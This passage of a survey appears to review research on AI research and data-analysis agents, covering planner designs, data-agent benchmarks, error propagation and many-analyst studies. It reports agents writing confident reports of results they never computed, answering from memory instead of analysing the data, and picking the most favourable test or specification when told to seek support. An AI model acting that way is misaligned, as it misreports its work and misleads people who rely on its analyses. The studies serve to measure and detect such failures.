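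They tested this design on ToolQA, a set of questions about databases and documents, against a plain ReAct agent. These are the average accuracies over four open models:

| Domain | Easy: ReAct (%) | Easy: planner (%) | Hard: ReAct (%) | Hard: planner (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airbnb | 61 | 69 | 22 | 26 |
| Coffee prices | 55 | 66 | 8 | 27 |
| Flights | 47 | 34 | 13 | 10 |
| Scientific papers | 9 | 7 | 13 | 19 |
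| Yelp | 63 | 52 | 40 | 25 |
| Average | 47 | 46 | 19 | 21 |

On easy questions, the planner often added unnecessary work, such as loading a database twice or checking a result that was already right. On hard questions, it outperformed the plain agent in three of five domains. The plain agent did better in the other two, flights and Yelp, which were also the only hard sets whose prompts included worked examples from the same domain. This fits Verma and colleagues' finding that ReAct depended heavily on how closely its examples matched the task.

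Much of the planner's advantage comes from one model. With plain ReAct, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b averaged 9% on the easy questions, while the other three models averaged about 60%. If gpt-oss-20b is excluded, plain ReAct leads on easy questions by about 60% to 52%, and the two designs are nearly level on hard ones. The separate planner helped gpt-oss-20b, which ran the loop poorly by itself, but did little for the other three models, which could already run it.

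A plain agent might also fail because it runs out of steps. The harness allowed it 20 steps, while the planner and executor could take up to 100 together. Molinari and Ciravegna therefore took the questions that gpt-oss-20b had solved with a planner but failed at the 20-step limit without one, and reran the plain agent on them with a limit of 100. Accuracy rose by only 4.8% on average. In the other cases, the agent followed a wrong approach, gave a wrong answer, or ran out of steps again.

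The researchers' conclusion that extra steps bring negligible benefit is too strong. The 4.8% appears to mean percentage points on the full benchmark, and the starting point was very low. On hard questions, the longer limit raised the model's average from about 8% to 14%, compared with 22% for the planner design. Extra steps therefore closed only about two-fifths of the gap, so the result still supports the planner for this model. But the researchers reran only questions that the planner had solved, and did not give the planner a second chance at those that only the plain agent had solved.

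Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Consistent Plan-Act for Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks*, tested newer and stronger models, mostly on games. In Sokoban, the agent pushes boxes onto targets and can easily push one into a corner, where it can no longer be moved. In MiniGrid, the agent follows instructions in a small world of rooms and objects. They had a strong model plan and a weaker one act, and also ran each model alone as a plain ReAct agent. The table gives average success rates, in per cent, over eight attempts at each level.

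| Stronger and weaker model | Sokoban: stronger alone | Sokoban: pair | Sokoban: weaker alone | MiniGrid: stronger alone | MiniGrid: pair | MiniGrid: weaker alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, Sonnet 5 | 95.4 | 84.2 | 70.9 | 60.0 | 33.1 | 33.4 |
| GPT-5.6-sol, GPT-5.6-terra | 83.8 | 75.1 | 66.2 | 54.5 | 38.6 | 31.4 |
| Kimi K3, Kimi K2.6 | 68.9 | 57.7 | 45.7 | 42.3 | 28.3 | 21.9 |
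| Qwen3.6-27B, Qwen3.5-9B | 22.6 | 12.0 | 6.2 | 22.8 | 13.9 | 7.9 |

The researchers also ran the four pairs on two further games, making 16 comparisons in total. The pair did worse than the stronger model alone in all 16 and better than the weaker model alone in 13. A good plan therefore usually improves a weak executor, but running the strong model throughout gave better results, so pairing makes sense mainly when the weaker model is much cheaper.

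Giving both roles to the same model shows the effect of the split itself. With the split, GPT-5.6-sol fell from 83.8% to 79.4% on Sokoban and barely changed on MiniGrid. The weaker GPT-5.6-terra barely changed on Sokoban but rose from 31.4% to 41.7% on MiniGrid. On 361 ordinary desktop tasks, Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-sol each did about equally well with or without the split. As with ToolQA, the split seems to help weaker models more, although none of these tests involves writing a research report.

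The planner and executor often interpret the same scene differently. In one Sokoban run, the planner correctly identified a box directly above the player, but the executor treated that square as empty, moved up "to get a better view", and pushed the box against a wall. Such disagreements occurred in 85% of the failed runs that the researchers analysed. They were also common in runs where the executor followed every instruction, so the 85% doesn't show that disagreement caused the failures. The researchers got better evidence by testing a remedy in which they had both models describe the scene, compared the descriptions automatically, and had the models discuss any conflict before acting. The Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 pair then reached 95.4% on Sokoban, the same as Opus 5 alone, but only 36.7% on MiniGrid.

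### Separating the decision to stop

A plain agent also approves its own actions and decides when its work is finished. *DeReAct* (Vohra, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives these two decisions to separate components without adding a planner. A critic checks that each proposed action is safe, has valid syntax and meets the task's explicit requirements, and can block it. A context manager rewrites a summary of the evidence after every action, and the run can't end until the manager finds enough evidence in the summary that the task is complete.

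Unlike the compact state in Tongyi DeepResearch, this summary is supposed to contain only facts that the tools returned, so a guess the agent makes at step 5 should not reappear as a finding at step 50. The manager is a language model, though, and can get the summary wrong.

| Model doing the task | GAIA: ReAct (%) | GAIA: DeReAct (%) | SWE-bench Verified: ReAct (%) | SWE-bench Verified: DeReAct (%) |
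|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder-480B | 34.9 | 41.4 | 37.0 | 44.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50.3 | 54.5 | 48.9 | 54.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61.6 | 62.6 | 65.9 | 65.6 |

The weaker models gained four to seven points in accuracy. The strongest, Opus 4.5, gained almost none, but its answers were better supported. An LLM judge that didn't know which answers were right found admissions of guessing in 21.0% of Opus 4.5's plain GAIA runs and 15.1% of its DeReAct runs. The share of runs with complete evidence rose from 61.3% to 69.7%. A benchmark that checks only the final answer would not detect this improvement, which matters to readers who rely on the report.

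The extra checks are expensive. A GAIA run with Opus 4.5 cost about 2.9 times as much as with plain ReAct. With Qwen3-Coder, the average cost rose from 2 cents to $3.67, because the manager rejected 93% of its attempts to finish and some runs went on for 1,000 steps. (Production systems would normally set a much lower limit.)

A manager that strictly reviews an agent's final answers doesn't help if it judges them badly. When Claude Haiku 4.5, a weaker model, managed Opus 4.5 on GAIA, it rejected 96% of Opus 4.5's final answers, and accuracy fell by five points. With Opus 4.5 in both roles, the rejection rate fell to 56% and accuracy recovered. On SWE-bench Verified, the agent can run software tests to check whether it has finished, but research questions rarely come with such tests.

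### Splitting a question among parallel agents

The best-known result for orchestrated research comes from Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system*, published in June 2025. A lead agent, Claude Opus 4, planned the research and sent Claude Sonnet 4 agents to investigate different parts of the question in parallel. Each of these agents had its own context window, so the system could read far more than would fit into one. On an internal test, the system did 90.2% better than Opus 4 working alone. This is a relative gain, as in a hypothetical rise from 40 to 76 points.

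The team of agents also used about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat. A single agent used about four times as many as a chat, so the team used nearly four times as many as the single agent. Anthropic reported that token use alone explained 80% of the variation in scores on BrowseComp. The 90.2% gain therefore doesn't separate the effect of dividing the work from the effect of doing more of it. A comparison at equal token use would have given the single agent more steps or several attempts.

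Tongyi DeepResearch's Heavy Mode uses the second of these. Several agents each research the whole question in compact-state mode, and another model reads their final states and writes one answer. The method depends on compression, because the full histories of just two or three agents could overflow the context window. Compared with a single plain run, Heavy Mode raised accuracy from 43.4% to 58.3% on BrowseComp and from 32.9% to 38.3% on Humanity's Last Exam. These gains combine the effects of parallel work and of managing the history, but they show that a system can improve a great deal without an orchestrator to divide the question.

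Making several attempts helps only if the system can identify the best one. In three separate plain runs on Humanity's Last Exam, the agent answered 45.9% of the questions correctly at least once. Heavy Mode scored 38.3%, so finding a right answer and choosing it appear to be different problems. An orchestrator has a similar problem because it receives its agents' notes instead of their sources, and a fact can change or lose its context in those notes.

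### When to fix a plan in advance

For the comparison of ten bakery chains, a fixed plan can settle the definitions before anyone sees the figures, an advantage that none of these experiments measured. If the plan is to divide annual sales by the average number of company-owned shops, all ten results will be comparable. Without such a plan, ten parallel agents might choose different definitions, and a single agent might change its definition halfway through. The user can also read the plan before the work starts and object to it.

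A plan can do harm when it no longer fits the facts and the executor keeps following it. Li, Zhang and colleagues gave executors impossible Sokoban goals and recorded whether they returned the goals to the planner. GPT-5.6-sol did so in 0.4% of its responses. When the researchers added an accurate description of the relevant facts, the rate rose to 94.5%, which shows that the model could recognise an impossible goal but needed a correct understanding of the situation to do so.

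In Sokoban, it is clear what counts as blocked. But an executor that missed the footnote about Marlow's franchised shops could still divide sales by the number of shops and get a plausible result, and no tool would return an error. A fixed plan for the ten chains therefore needs a step that checks what each company counts as a shop.

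## Data agents: where analyses of databases and files go wrong

The agent in the bakery example could read its figures directly from two reports. Company data is usually messier. Sales might be in one database and shop records in another, with different codes for the same shop, and a shop's opening date might appear only in a manager's notes. A data agent has to find the right tables, match their records and write code to compute the answer. Benchmarks for data agents come with answer keys, so researchers can identify a wrong answer and trace it back to the step that caused it.

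### A benchmark of deliberately messy databases

For *Can AI Agents Answer Your Data Questions?* (2026), Ma, Shankar and colleagues interviewed six companies building data agents and designed a test around the difficulties the companies described. Their Data Agent Benchmark has 104 questions about 17 datasets. Every question requires at least two databases, and 84% require the agent to extract values from free text. In 73%, identifiers for the same item are formatted differently in different tables, such as "bid_123" and "bref_123" for one book. 62% require knowledge that isn't in the data, for example that stock volatility should be computed from prices adjusted for splits and dividends.

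The companies' own data was confidential, so the researchers took public datasets and made them messy. In a set of book reviews, they deleted the columns for publication date, publisher and language, and had GPT-4o work those values into a prose description. In a set of government contracts, they wrote the amounts in many different ways, from "1.5M" to "one million five hundred thousand dollars", and imitated scanning errors in the contract numbers by swapping characters, such as 0 for O. They computed the correct answers from the original data. They left out open-ended questions, such as why sales are falling, because competent analysts can reach different answers.

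Each agent received a question, a description of the databases, and hints about the alterations. Gemini 3.1 Pro ran in a plain ReAct harness with four tools for listing a database's tables, querying a database, running Python code and returning an answer. GPT-5.5 ran in Codex, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 ran in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. A script checked whether the correct answer appeared in the response, allowing for small differences in numbers and spelling. It ignored any incorrect material around the answer, so an agent that forgot a filter and listed too many books could still pass. The scores probably miss some errors of this kind.

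Each agent attempted every question five times. The benchmark reports pass@$k$, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts drawn from the $n$ available is right. If $c$ of the $n$ attempts are right, then

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}.$$

An agent that gets a question right in two of five attempts scores 0.4 on pass@1 and 1 on pass@5.

| Agent | Pass@1 (%) | Total cost | Tool calls per attempt |
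|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 in Codex | 57 | $484 | 12.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro in a ReAct harness | 52 | $294 | 24.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code | 48 | $705 | 30.3 |

No agent exceeded 70% on pass@5. All three scored 93% on the book reviews, between 8% and 18% on a set of software vulnerabilities, and 0% on a set of patents. The developers of all three models have since released stronger ones, so the kinds of mistake these agents made are more informative than their scores.

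GPT-5.5 usually wrote one large program that inspected the tables, queried them and computed the answer, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 split the same work into many small commands. Ma and colleagues attribute much of the cost difference to this. The comparison can't show whether larger programs also made the answers more accurate, because the models and harnesses differed too.

Knowing that the data has a fault is of limited use to an agent that can't repair it. Removing the hints changed average accuracy by four points at most. Sometimes a hint did harm. On one question about sales records, an agent replaced a right answer with a wrong one after reading a hint about corrupted identifiers that applied only to other questions. On the government contracts, Gemini tried to repair the contract numbers when given the hints, and made 49 tool calls per attempt instead of 23. Its accuracy was 40% with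 the hints and 42% without them. Claude also did more work with the hints and scored slightly lower, while GPT-5.5 scored 50% with them and 38% without.

### Right data, wrong computation

Two of the researchers read 30 failed attempts on the book reviews and defined five failure modes. They then had GPT-5 label 196 wrong answers, one for each question that each agent had failed. They gave it the full trajectory and the correct answer, and it normally chose the single failure mode that best explained the mistake. The researchers later repeated the labelling with GPT-5.4.

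| Failure mode | Example | GPT-5 labels (%) | GPT-5.4 labels (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attempt | Refuses without calling a tool | 1 | 1 |
| Wrong plan | Adds a limit of 200 reviews that the question doesn't mention | 31 | 42 |
| Wrong data | Looks for a book's language in the wrong column | 11 | 13 |
| Wrong implementation | Extracts part of an ISBN as the publication year | 57 | 44 |
| Runtime error | A request times out | – | – |

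The shares cover only attempts that returned an answer, so they exclude runtime errors, which were rare. Wrong plans and wrong implementations together make up 88% of GPT-5's labels, though the paper gives the figure as 90%. Ma and colleagues conclude that agents typically select the right data but then choose the wrong computation or make mistakes in carrying out the computation.

That conclusion holds with either judge, since the two categories make up 86% of GPT-5.4's labels. The split between planning and implementation errors is much less certain. GPT-5 found nearly twice as many implementation errors as planning errors, while GPT-5.4 found about equal numbers. One of the researchers checked 30 of GPT-5's labels and found 20 exact matches, three partial matches and seven mismatches.

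One common mistake shows why it is hard to separate wrong plans from wrong implementations. A question asks which decade's books have the highest average rating. Suppose a decade has two books, one with a single rating of 5 and the other with nine ratings of 3. The average of all ten ratings is 3.2, but an agent that first averages each book's ratings and then averages the two results gets 4.0. The researchers give this as an example of a wrong plan, yet their instructions to the judge list a very similar mistake, dividing by the number of entities instead of the number of records, as a wrong implementation. A developer trying to fix the agent would want to know whether it misunderstood the question or wrote the wrong code, but the final program may not show which.

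### Why fixed patterns fail on text

When the agents needed a value from a text field, they almost always wrote a regular expression, a pattern of characters to search for. One agent looked for publication years by searching each book's details for any four digits beginning with 19 or 20 and taking the smallest match. For a book published in 2004, the pattern also matched the digits 1932 inside the ISBN, the book's identification number. The code therefore dated the book to 1932 and put its ratings in the wrong decade.

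Patterns can also match too little. Dates in the patent data took forms such as "dated 5th March 2019" and "March the 18th, 2019", and no pattern the agents wrote covered them all. An agent can count the blanks left by missed dates, but a wrong match is harder to notice because it looks like any other value. In a set of cancer records, a search for "MALE" also matched "FEMALE", and every patient it mislabelled still had a valid entry for sex. The agent would have to compare a sample of its results with the original text to catch this error.

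A language model could extract the value from each entry. It would handle varied wording better, but it would cost more on a large table and make some errors of its own. Only Claude Sonnet 4.6 did this, and only on a set of news articles. Ma and colleagues suggest giving agents ready-made tools for reading dates and other values, but did not test this.

Some of the difficulty is artificial, because the researchers deliberately varied certain columns so much that no short pattern could clean them. Ordinary company records may be easier to clean. Sun, Zhong and colleagues (2026) reduced this problem in *AgenticDataBench* by taking 102 of their 344 tasks from real work at Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company.

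### One duplicate row and a wrong company total

*DAComp* (Lei, Meng and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on data pipelines, which are series of programs that each build new tables from earlier ones. The paper gives an example of how a small fault in an early table can become a large error in a company's accounts. The example involves a join, which combines rows from two tables when they share an identifier.

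The company has two advertising accounts. Account A001 spent 10,000 and the other spent 15,000. The pipeline keeps old versions of each account's details and marks the latest version as current, but A001 has two rows marked as current.

| Stage | Faulty pipeline | Correct pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| Clean the account list | Two current rows for A001 | One current row for A001 |
| Join accounts to spending and add up | A001 spent 20,000 | A001 spent 10,000 |
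| Total for the company | 35,000 | 25,000 |
| Average per account | 17,500 | 12,500 |

The join attaches A001's spending to both of its current rows, so the sum counts the 10,000 twice. The last program correctly adds 20,000 and 15,000 and divides by two accounts, so a checker who read only that program would find nothing wrong, even though the total is 40% too high. Counting the rows marked as current for each account would reveal the error, and so would comparing the total with the sum of the original spending table. Lei and colleagues included duplicates of this kind among the traps they designed for their synthetic data.

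Another part of *DAComp* asks agents to analyse data and write a report. In one case, the agent had to select records by educational requirement. It correctly filtered a column that listed the requirement, but some records stated it only in the text of the job description, and the agent's plan omitted both steps that would have searched there. As a result, it analysed only 9,073 of the 11,838 matching records, missing 23%. The missing records may also differ from the rest, since an employer who describes a requirement in prose might be hiring for a different kind of job. Repeating the agent's calculations would not reveal the problem, because its code followed the plan.

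In a second report, the plan was sound, but the agent took a simple average of unit prices instead of the weighted average it needed, and drew misleading conclusions about which sales channels were profitable. Lei and colleagues classify this as an execution error, although it resembles the averaging mistake that Ma and colleagues attribute to planning. In a third report, on students with suicidal thoughts, the agent calculated everything correctly but only repeated the figures when the task called for a profile of the students at highest risk. It also left out a required safety notice.

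Across four models, execution and calculation caused about 59% of the failures in these reports, while planning and interpretation caused about 20% each. The Data Agent Benchmark has no category for interpretation because its questions have definite answers, so an agent could do well on it and still explain its results badly.

### When the agent has to find the data

The agents in the Data Agent Benchmark knew which databases to use, which helps to explain why so few of them chose the wrong data. *CODA-BENCH* (Zhang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) requires agents to find the relevant files themselves. Each of its 1,009 tasks gives the agent a question and a file system with an average of 980 files. The researchers grouped related datasets by analysing which ones analysts tended to use together in notebooks on Kaggle, a website where people share datasets and analyses. An agent looking for television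 genres might therefore find several similar collections of television data.

The best agent, GPT-5.5 in the Mini-SWE-agent harness, answered 61.1% of the questions correctly. Finding the files was a large part of the difficulty. On a harder set of 119 tasks, GPT-5.5 in the OpenHands harness scored 44.5% when it had to find the files itself and 68.9% when the researchers told it where they were.

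The researchers also read a sample of 200 failures and compared GPT-5.5 with Kimi K2.6, a weaker model, in the same harness.

| Cause of failure | GPT-5.5 (% of failures) | Kimi K2.6 (% of failures) |
|---|---|---|
| Did not find the right data | 33.0 | 40.7 |
| Wrong analysis code | 44.0 | 34.7 |
| Crashes, time limits and similar problems | 6.5 | 12.6 |
| Misunderstood the question or data | 16.5 | 12.0 |

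Zhang and colleagues conclude that weaker models fail more often at finding data and stronger models at analysing it. Their percentages are shares of each model's failures, and GPT-5.5 failed 40.3% of all tasks while Kimi K2.6 failed 56.2%. Assuming the samples are representative, GPT-5.5 failed about 18% of all tasks because of wrong code and about 13% because it didn't find the data. For Kimi, the figures were about 20% and 23%. GPT-5.5's main advantage was in finding the data, so wrong code made up a larger share of its failures even though it wasn't more frequent than Kimi's. With only two models and a fairly small sample, this is at best suggestive evidence of a general pattern.

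Someone checking a report can start with the list of files the agent opened, because correcting the code will not help if the agent used the wrong file. If a stronger agent used the right file, the checker has to read the calculation.

### Measuring how errors spread

Because errors propagate, a count of wrong steps doesn't show how many separate mistakes an agent made. Lei and colleagues therefore scored each component of a pipeline in two ways. For the first score, they gave the component correct inputs and checked its output. For the second, they ran the components in order and gave a component no credit if anything it depended on was wrong. When GPT-5 built pipelines from scratch, it scored 62% with correct inputs and 31% under the stricter rule. The difference shows how much of the work depended on earlier errors, but the stricter rule exaggerates the damage if a component would have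 produced the right result anyway.

In *AgentEval*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) tried to separate original mistakes from inherited ones. They drew each run as a graph with an arrow from every step to the later steps that used its output. GPT-4o scored each step from 1 to 5, and a step failed if its score fell below a threshold. They counted a failed step as inherited if it depended directly on another failed step, and as a root cause otherwise.

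In 450 runs, they found 847 failed steps, of which 312 were root causes and 535 were inherited. Each root cause therefore led to an average of 1.7 inherited failures. In the Marlow example, misreading 150 shops as 105 would be the root cause, while the wrong calculation and the wrong sentence in the report would be inherited failures.

The rule can count new mistakes as inherited. If the Marlow agent misread the shop count and then also divided shops by sales, the rule would count the second mistake as inherited because the step before it had failed. The rule can also miss inherited errors. The judge assessed most steps by how well they used the information they received, so a step that did sensible work with a wrong number might pass. The first problem makes the inherited share too high and the second makes it too low, and the net effect is unknown.

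Human experts agreed with the method's choice of root cause in 72% of cases, while pairs of experts agreed with each other in 81%. The researchers also replaced the supposed root cause with a correct output in 30 failed runs and scored the later steps again. The scores improved in 26 runs. This is better evidence that the early mistake mattered, although some of the improvement may come from the judge giving higher marks when given a correct input. The agents used older models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B, their runs averaged about four to six steps, and only a third of the runs were data analysis. The split of 312 to 535 may be quite different for a current agent over a hundred steps.

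In the same study, when GPT-4o judged only the last step, it identified 41% of the failed steps that human experts had found. When it judged every step along with the results that step depended on, it identified 89%. A judge that sees only the last step can't detect an earlier failure unless its effects are visible there.

Liao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *StateGuard*, measured propagation by comparing results built on errors with results built on correct work. Let $e_i$ be 1 if result $i$ is wrong and 0 if it is right. Let $U_1$ be the set of results that depend directly on at least one wrong result, and $U_0$ the set of those that do not. Their dependency contamination rate (DCR) is

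$$\text{DCR} = \frac{1}{|U_1|}\sum_{i \in U_1} e_i \; - \; \frac{1}{|U_0|}\sum_{i \in U_0} e_i.$$

The DCR is the error rate among results that depend on an earlier error minus the error rate among results that don't. If 80% of the first group and 25% of the second are wrong, the DCR is 55 percentage points.

Their system, StateGuard, tries to reduce propagation by adding a second, small model that monitors the agent. This model records each constraint, variable and conclusion, and which results depend on which. In one task, the user revises a company's cost of goods partway through a calculation of investment returns. An ordinary agent continues to use figures based on the old cost. StateGuard marks those figures as invalid and prompts the agent to recompute them. If a warning isn't enough, the harness can delete the invalid results or return the agent to an earlier state.

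StateGuard raised the accuracy of a DeepSeek-V4-Pro agent on a benchmark of long analyses from 44.5% to 54.1%. Average DCR across two benchmarks fell only from 60.25 to 55.90 points. Results that depended on a mistake were still far more likely to be wrong than other results, so the system probably helped more by preventing mistakes than by stopping them from spreading. The gain in accuracy seems to come from the checking. When the researchers replaced it with a model that only kept free-form notes, accuracy was 43.2%, slightly below the agent alone.

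The DCR is also an imperfect measure of error propagation. An agent is likely to make several mistakes in a hard analysis even if none causes another, and these clustered errors raise the DCR. A poor agent can have a low DCR because it gets most results wrong whatever they depend on. DataMind, an agent specialised in data analysis, answered only 2.5% of the questions in the long analyses correctly, yet its DCR was 28.0, compared with 62.6 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. A drop in DCR is therefore an improvement only if accuracy does not also drop.

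### An error that leaves every ratio intact

These errors are harder to find in longer research projects. In *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch*, Fei, Liu and colleagues (2026) had eight combinations of model and harness each carry out 100 research tasks, from the first idea to a written report. They identified 45 failure patterns in the 800 trajectories. They argue that these patterns all arise because agents don't adequately check what they produced against what they found, or revise it when the two disagree.

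The researchers attribute this weakness to the models because the same patterns appeared in all eight combinations of model and harness. However, each model ran in only one harness, so the experiment can't rule out a weakness that the harnesses share. Six of the models ran in Claude Code, and the other two each ran in their own harness.

Many of the failures, such as a claimed result that the agent's code did not produce, were invisible in the written reports. In 50 trajectories labelled by experts, a judge that read only the transcript found 63.5% of the failures, while one that could also open the data, logs and code, and run the code, found 80.7%.

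An invented example shows why access to the data and code can matter. Suppose an agent compares two weather models by their root-mean-square error, a common measure of how far forecasts are from the observed temperatures. It squares each error, adds up the squares to get $S$, divides by the number of forecasts $n$ and takes the square root:

$$\text{RMSE} = \sqrt{\frac{S}{n}}.$$

By accident, every forecast appears twice in the agent's table. This does no harm at first, because it doubles both $S$ and $n$. The agent then notices the duplicates and corrects the number of forecasts, but forgets to remove the duplicates from the sum. Its formula has become

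$$\sqrt{\frac{2S}{n}} = \sqrt{2} \times \sqrt{\frac{S}{n}} \approx 1.41 \times \sqrt{\frac{S}{n}}.$$

If the true errors are 2.0°C and 2.5°C, the agent reports 2.83°C and 3.54°C. The second model's error is still 25% larger than the first's. Other comparisons between models based on ratios are also correct, so a reader who checks the results against one another will find no problem. The agent's log might even be reassuring, since it records that the agent found and fixed the duplicates. To catch the mistake, someone has to recompute one of the figures from the original forecasts or compare it with a reliable figure from elsewhere.

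## Many AI analysts given one dataset

Repeating the calculation behind a report can reveal a doubled sum, but not whether another reasonable analysis would lead to a different conclusion. Marlow's 5.5% rise, for instance, depended on how the agent counted the shops.

Scientists use many-analyst studies, in which independent teams test the same hypothesis on the same data, to see how much the results depend on the analysts' choices. Such studies are rare because coordinating dozens of teams takes months or years. Agents make them possible with far less time and coordination. In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) had ReAct agents carry out 4,946 analyses of three datasets, varying the model and the wording of the prompt.

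### Nearly five thousand analyses

Each agent received a dataset, a hypothesis and a definition of the quantity to estimate. It cleaned the data, chose a statistical method, and wrote a report on whether the data supported the hypothesis. The researchers fixed the quantity in advance because analysts who estimate different quantities, such as a difference in risk and a ratio of odds, can report different numbers without disagreeing.

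| Data | Hypothesis | Quantity to estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Football players and referees | Referees are more likely to give red cards to dark-skinned players than to light-skinned ones | Adjusted difference in the chance of a red card |
| A randomised trial of AI help for programmers | AI help makes tasks take longer | Ratio of average task times with and without AI |
| US election surveys | People who watch more TV news have policy views that fit their declared ideology more closely | Association between TV news and a mismatch of ideology and policy views |

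The agents ran on four models with five framings of the task. The neutral framing was a request for a rigorous analysis. The sceptical framing added that the hypothesis was probably false, and the confident framing included an instruction to expect confirmation. Under the remaining two, the agent had to search for support by trying many specifications (combinations of analytic choices) and presenting the most favourable one it could defend. Under the stronger of these, it also had to hide the purpose of the exercise and maximise the evidence by whatever means. Both still prohibited inventing data.

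An AI auditor, Claude Sonnet 4.5, then read the full transcript of each run, including the code and its output. Pilot runs had shown why this was necessary. Some agents had written confident reports of results they never computed, and others had recalled the published red-card findings instead of analysing the data. In the full experiment, 67% of runs passed. The rest had faults such as invented results, the wrong quantity, or no measure of uncertainty. The table gives the share of runs that failed, in per cent:

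| Model | Sceptical | Neutral | Confident | Seek support | Seek support, stronger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 21 | 29 | 21 | 39 | 32 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 8 | 5 | 3 | 41 | 48 |
| Qwen3 235B | 13 | 19 | 17 | 33 | 57 |
| Qwen3 Coder 480B | 31 | 29 | 31 | 82 | 84 |
| All models | 21 | 23 | 22 | 53 | 57 |

Telling an agent to search for support more than doubled the overall failure rate, while telling it what to expect made almost no difference. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest overall failure rate, at 18%, but it was also the auditor, and its audits may have been biased towards its own style of work.

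The runs that passed still produced widely different results. In the TV news analyses, the estimates ranged from negative to positive. The agents differed in how many control variables they used, which regression methods they chose, how they calculated uncertainty and how they combined the election years.

### How one choice can reverse an answer

Two sound analyses can reach opposite answers even when the question is simpler. In *When AI Analysts Disagree*, Gao and Xiao (2026) gave 150 Claude Code agents ten years of trading records for a large US stock-market fund. One task was to estimate the annual change in trading volume. Agents that measured volume in dollars found a rise of 6.1% a year, while agents that counted shares found a fall of 4.6%.

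Both results can be right because the price of a share changes. Suppose investors trade 100 million shares at $200 in one year and 95 million at $225 in the next. The number of shares traded falls by 5%, but their total value rises by about 7%, from $20 billion to about $21.4 billion. "Trading volume" could mean either the number of shares traded (share volume) or their total value (dollar volume).

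The choice of measure explained 95% of the variation in the agents' estimates. The middle half of all 150 estimates spanned 10.7 percentage points, but among agents that used the same measure it spanned at most 0.25 points, because they did the calculation in nearly the same way.

Other choices are easier to overlook. In an efficient market, one price change should not predict the next, so some agents measured efficiency by the correlation between successive changes. Those that kept the sign of the correlation typically found a fall of 0.6% a year, while those that took its absolute value found a rise of 1.6%. When a correlation moves from −0.05 to −0.06, it falls but its absolute value rises. A report could call either calculation "the trend in autocorrelation", and a reader would have to check the code to see which one the agent used.

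The model also affects the choice. Of the 150 Claude agents, 60 counted shares, but when Gao and Xiao gave the same task to 35 agents running on OpenAI models, 34 did. A user who ran only the OpenAI agents would have seen almost all of them report that volume was falling. They would have agreed because the models shared a tendency to count shares, since the same data also support the opposite answer.

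### What a prompt can change

In the experiment by Bertran and colleagues, moving from the sceptical framing to the stronger support-seeking one raised the share of runs that supported the hypothesis by between 34 percentage points (TV news) and 66 (the programming trial). The researchers do not say whether these figures include the runs that failed the audit. Screening narrowed the gap, because the auditor rejected many of the most aggressive searches, but a gap remained among the runs that passed.

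Most of the shift came from the instruction to search. The sceptical and confident framings produced only modestly different results, which suggests that a user's stated opinion does little harm by itself. Two studies of whether immigration reduces support for the welfare state disagree about the effect of a stated opinion.

In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) gave Claude Code agents the views of either a pro-immigration or an anti-immigration researcher and told them all to analyse the data rigorously. Each agent fitted ten statistical models in each of ten rounds, then chose one of the 100 to report. The pro-immigration agents tended to report that immigration raised support for welfare, while the anti-immigration agents tended to report that it lowered support. The gap between their average estimates was 72% as large as the gap between human researchers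 with those views. A smaller gap appeared even after Miao and colleagues shuffled the data to break any real connection between immigration and attitudes.

Across this question and three others, 86% of 160 reports passed an AI review for major methodological errors. When a panel of three human experts reviewed a sample of 40 reports, a majority of the panel found no major error in 78% of them.

*AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on the same immigration question and got a different result. Agents with an anti-immigration view used different methods, but their average estimates and conclusions did not shift. However, explicitly telling Claude Code to look for supporting findings raised the share of its reports that supported the hypothesis from 10% to 90%, while its estimates barely changed. The agent had left out the rule for turning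 estimates into a conclusion, such as requiring four of six estimates to be negative and statistically significant (unlikely to arise by chance alone). A reader could catch this by comparing the conclusion with the full set of estimates.

The difference in procedure may explain much of the conflict. Miao and colleagues had their agents run a long search and then choose a single result to report. The two groups of agents had nearly identical results in the first round, but the gap between them grew with each round of searching and again when they chose what to report. The agents in the other study planned their own analyses, and a typical Claude Code run delivered about 50 estimates instead of one. The models also differed, so we can't tell from these studies how much each factor contributed. A single result chosen from a long search is more worrying for a reader, because the alternatives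 may not appear in the report.

A user who wants a particular answer may be able to get it by running the agent repeatedly, even without a biased prompt. If one run in ten reaches the desired conclusion, 22 independent runs have a 90% chance of producing it at least once. At the $1.68 per run that Miao and colleagues report, 22 runs would cost about $37. The user could then publish the favourable report with its code and data, and anyone who reran the code would get the same numbers.

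### Are the agents at fault, or is the question uncertain?

Some of the spread comes from poor analysis. In *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science*, Rewolinski, Zane and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's Codex datasets with the values in every column shuffled, so that no real relationship remained. Codex still sometimes answered with a strong yes. In some runs it misunderstood statistical significance, and in others it tried several tests and relied on the most favourable one.

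Models' analyses can also vary for reasons that have little to do with the question. In *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes*, Cui and Alexander (2026) asked six models to write code that analysed public appointments in New Brunswick, with ten attempts at each setting. Results could differ even between attempts with identical settings, and across the experiment the estimated trends differed in size and sign. The programs differed in how they sorted records and treated missing values, and some left out files. The models wrote their code without seeing its output, so an agent that can inspect its results might avoid some of these differences.

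Human experts also disagree. The red-card data come from a 2018 study in which Raphael Silberzahn and colleagues recruited 29 teams of researchers. Twenty found statistically significant evidence of bias and nine did not. Their estimates of dark-skinned players' odds of a red card ranged from slightly lower than light-skinned players' odds to almost three times as high. In *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis* (2022), 73 teams studied immigration and social policy, and no two reported the same set of numbers. The organisers catalogued the teams' decisions in detail but could explain less than 2.6% of the variation in the results.

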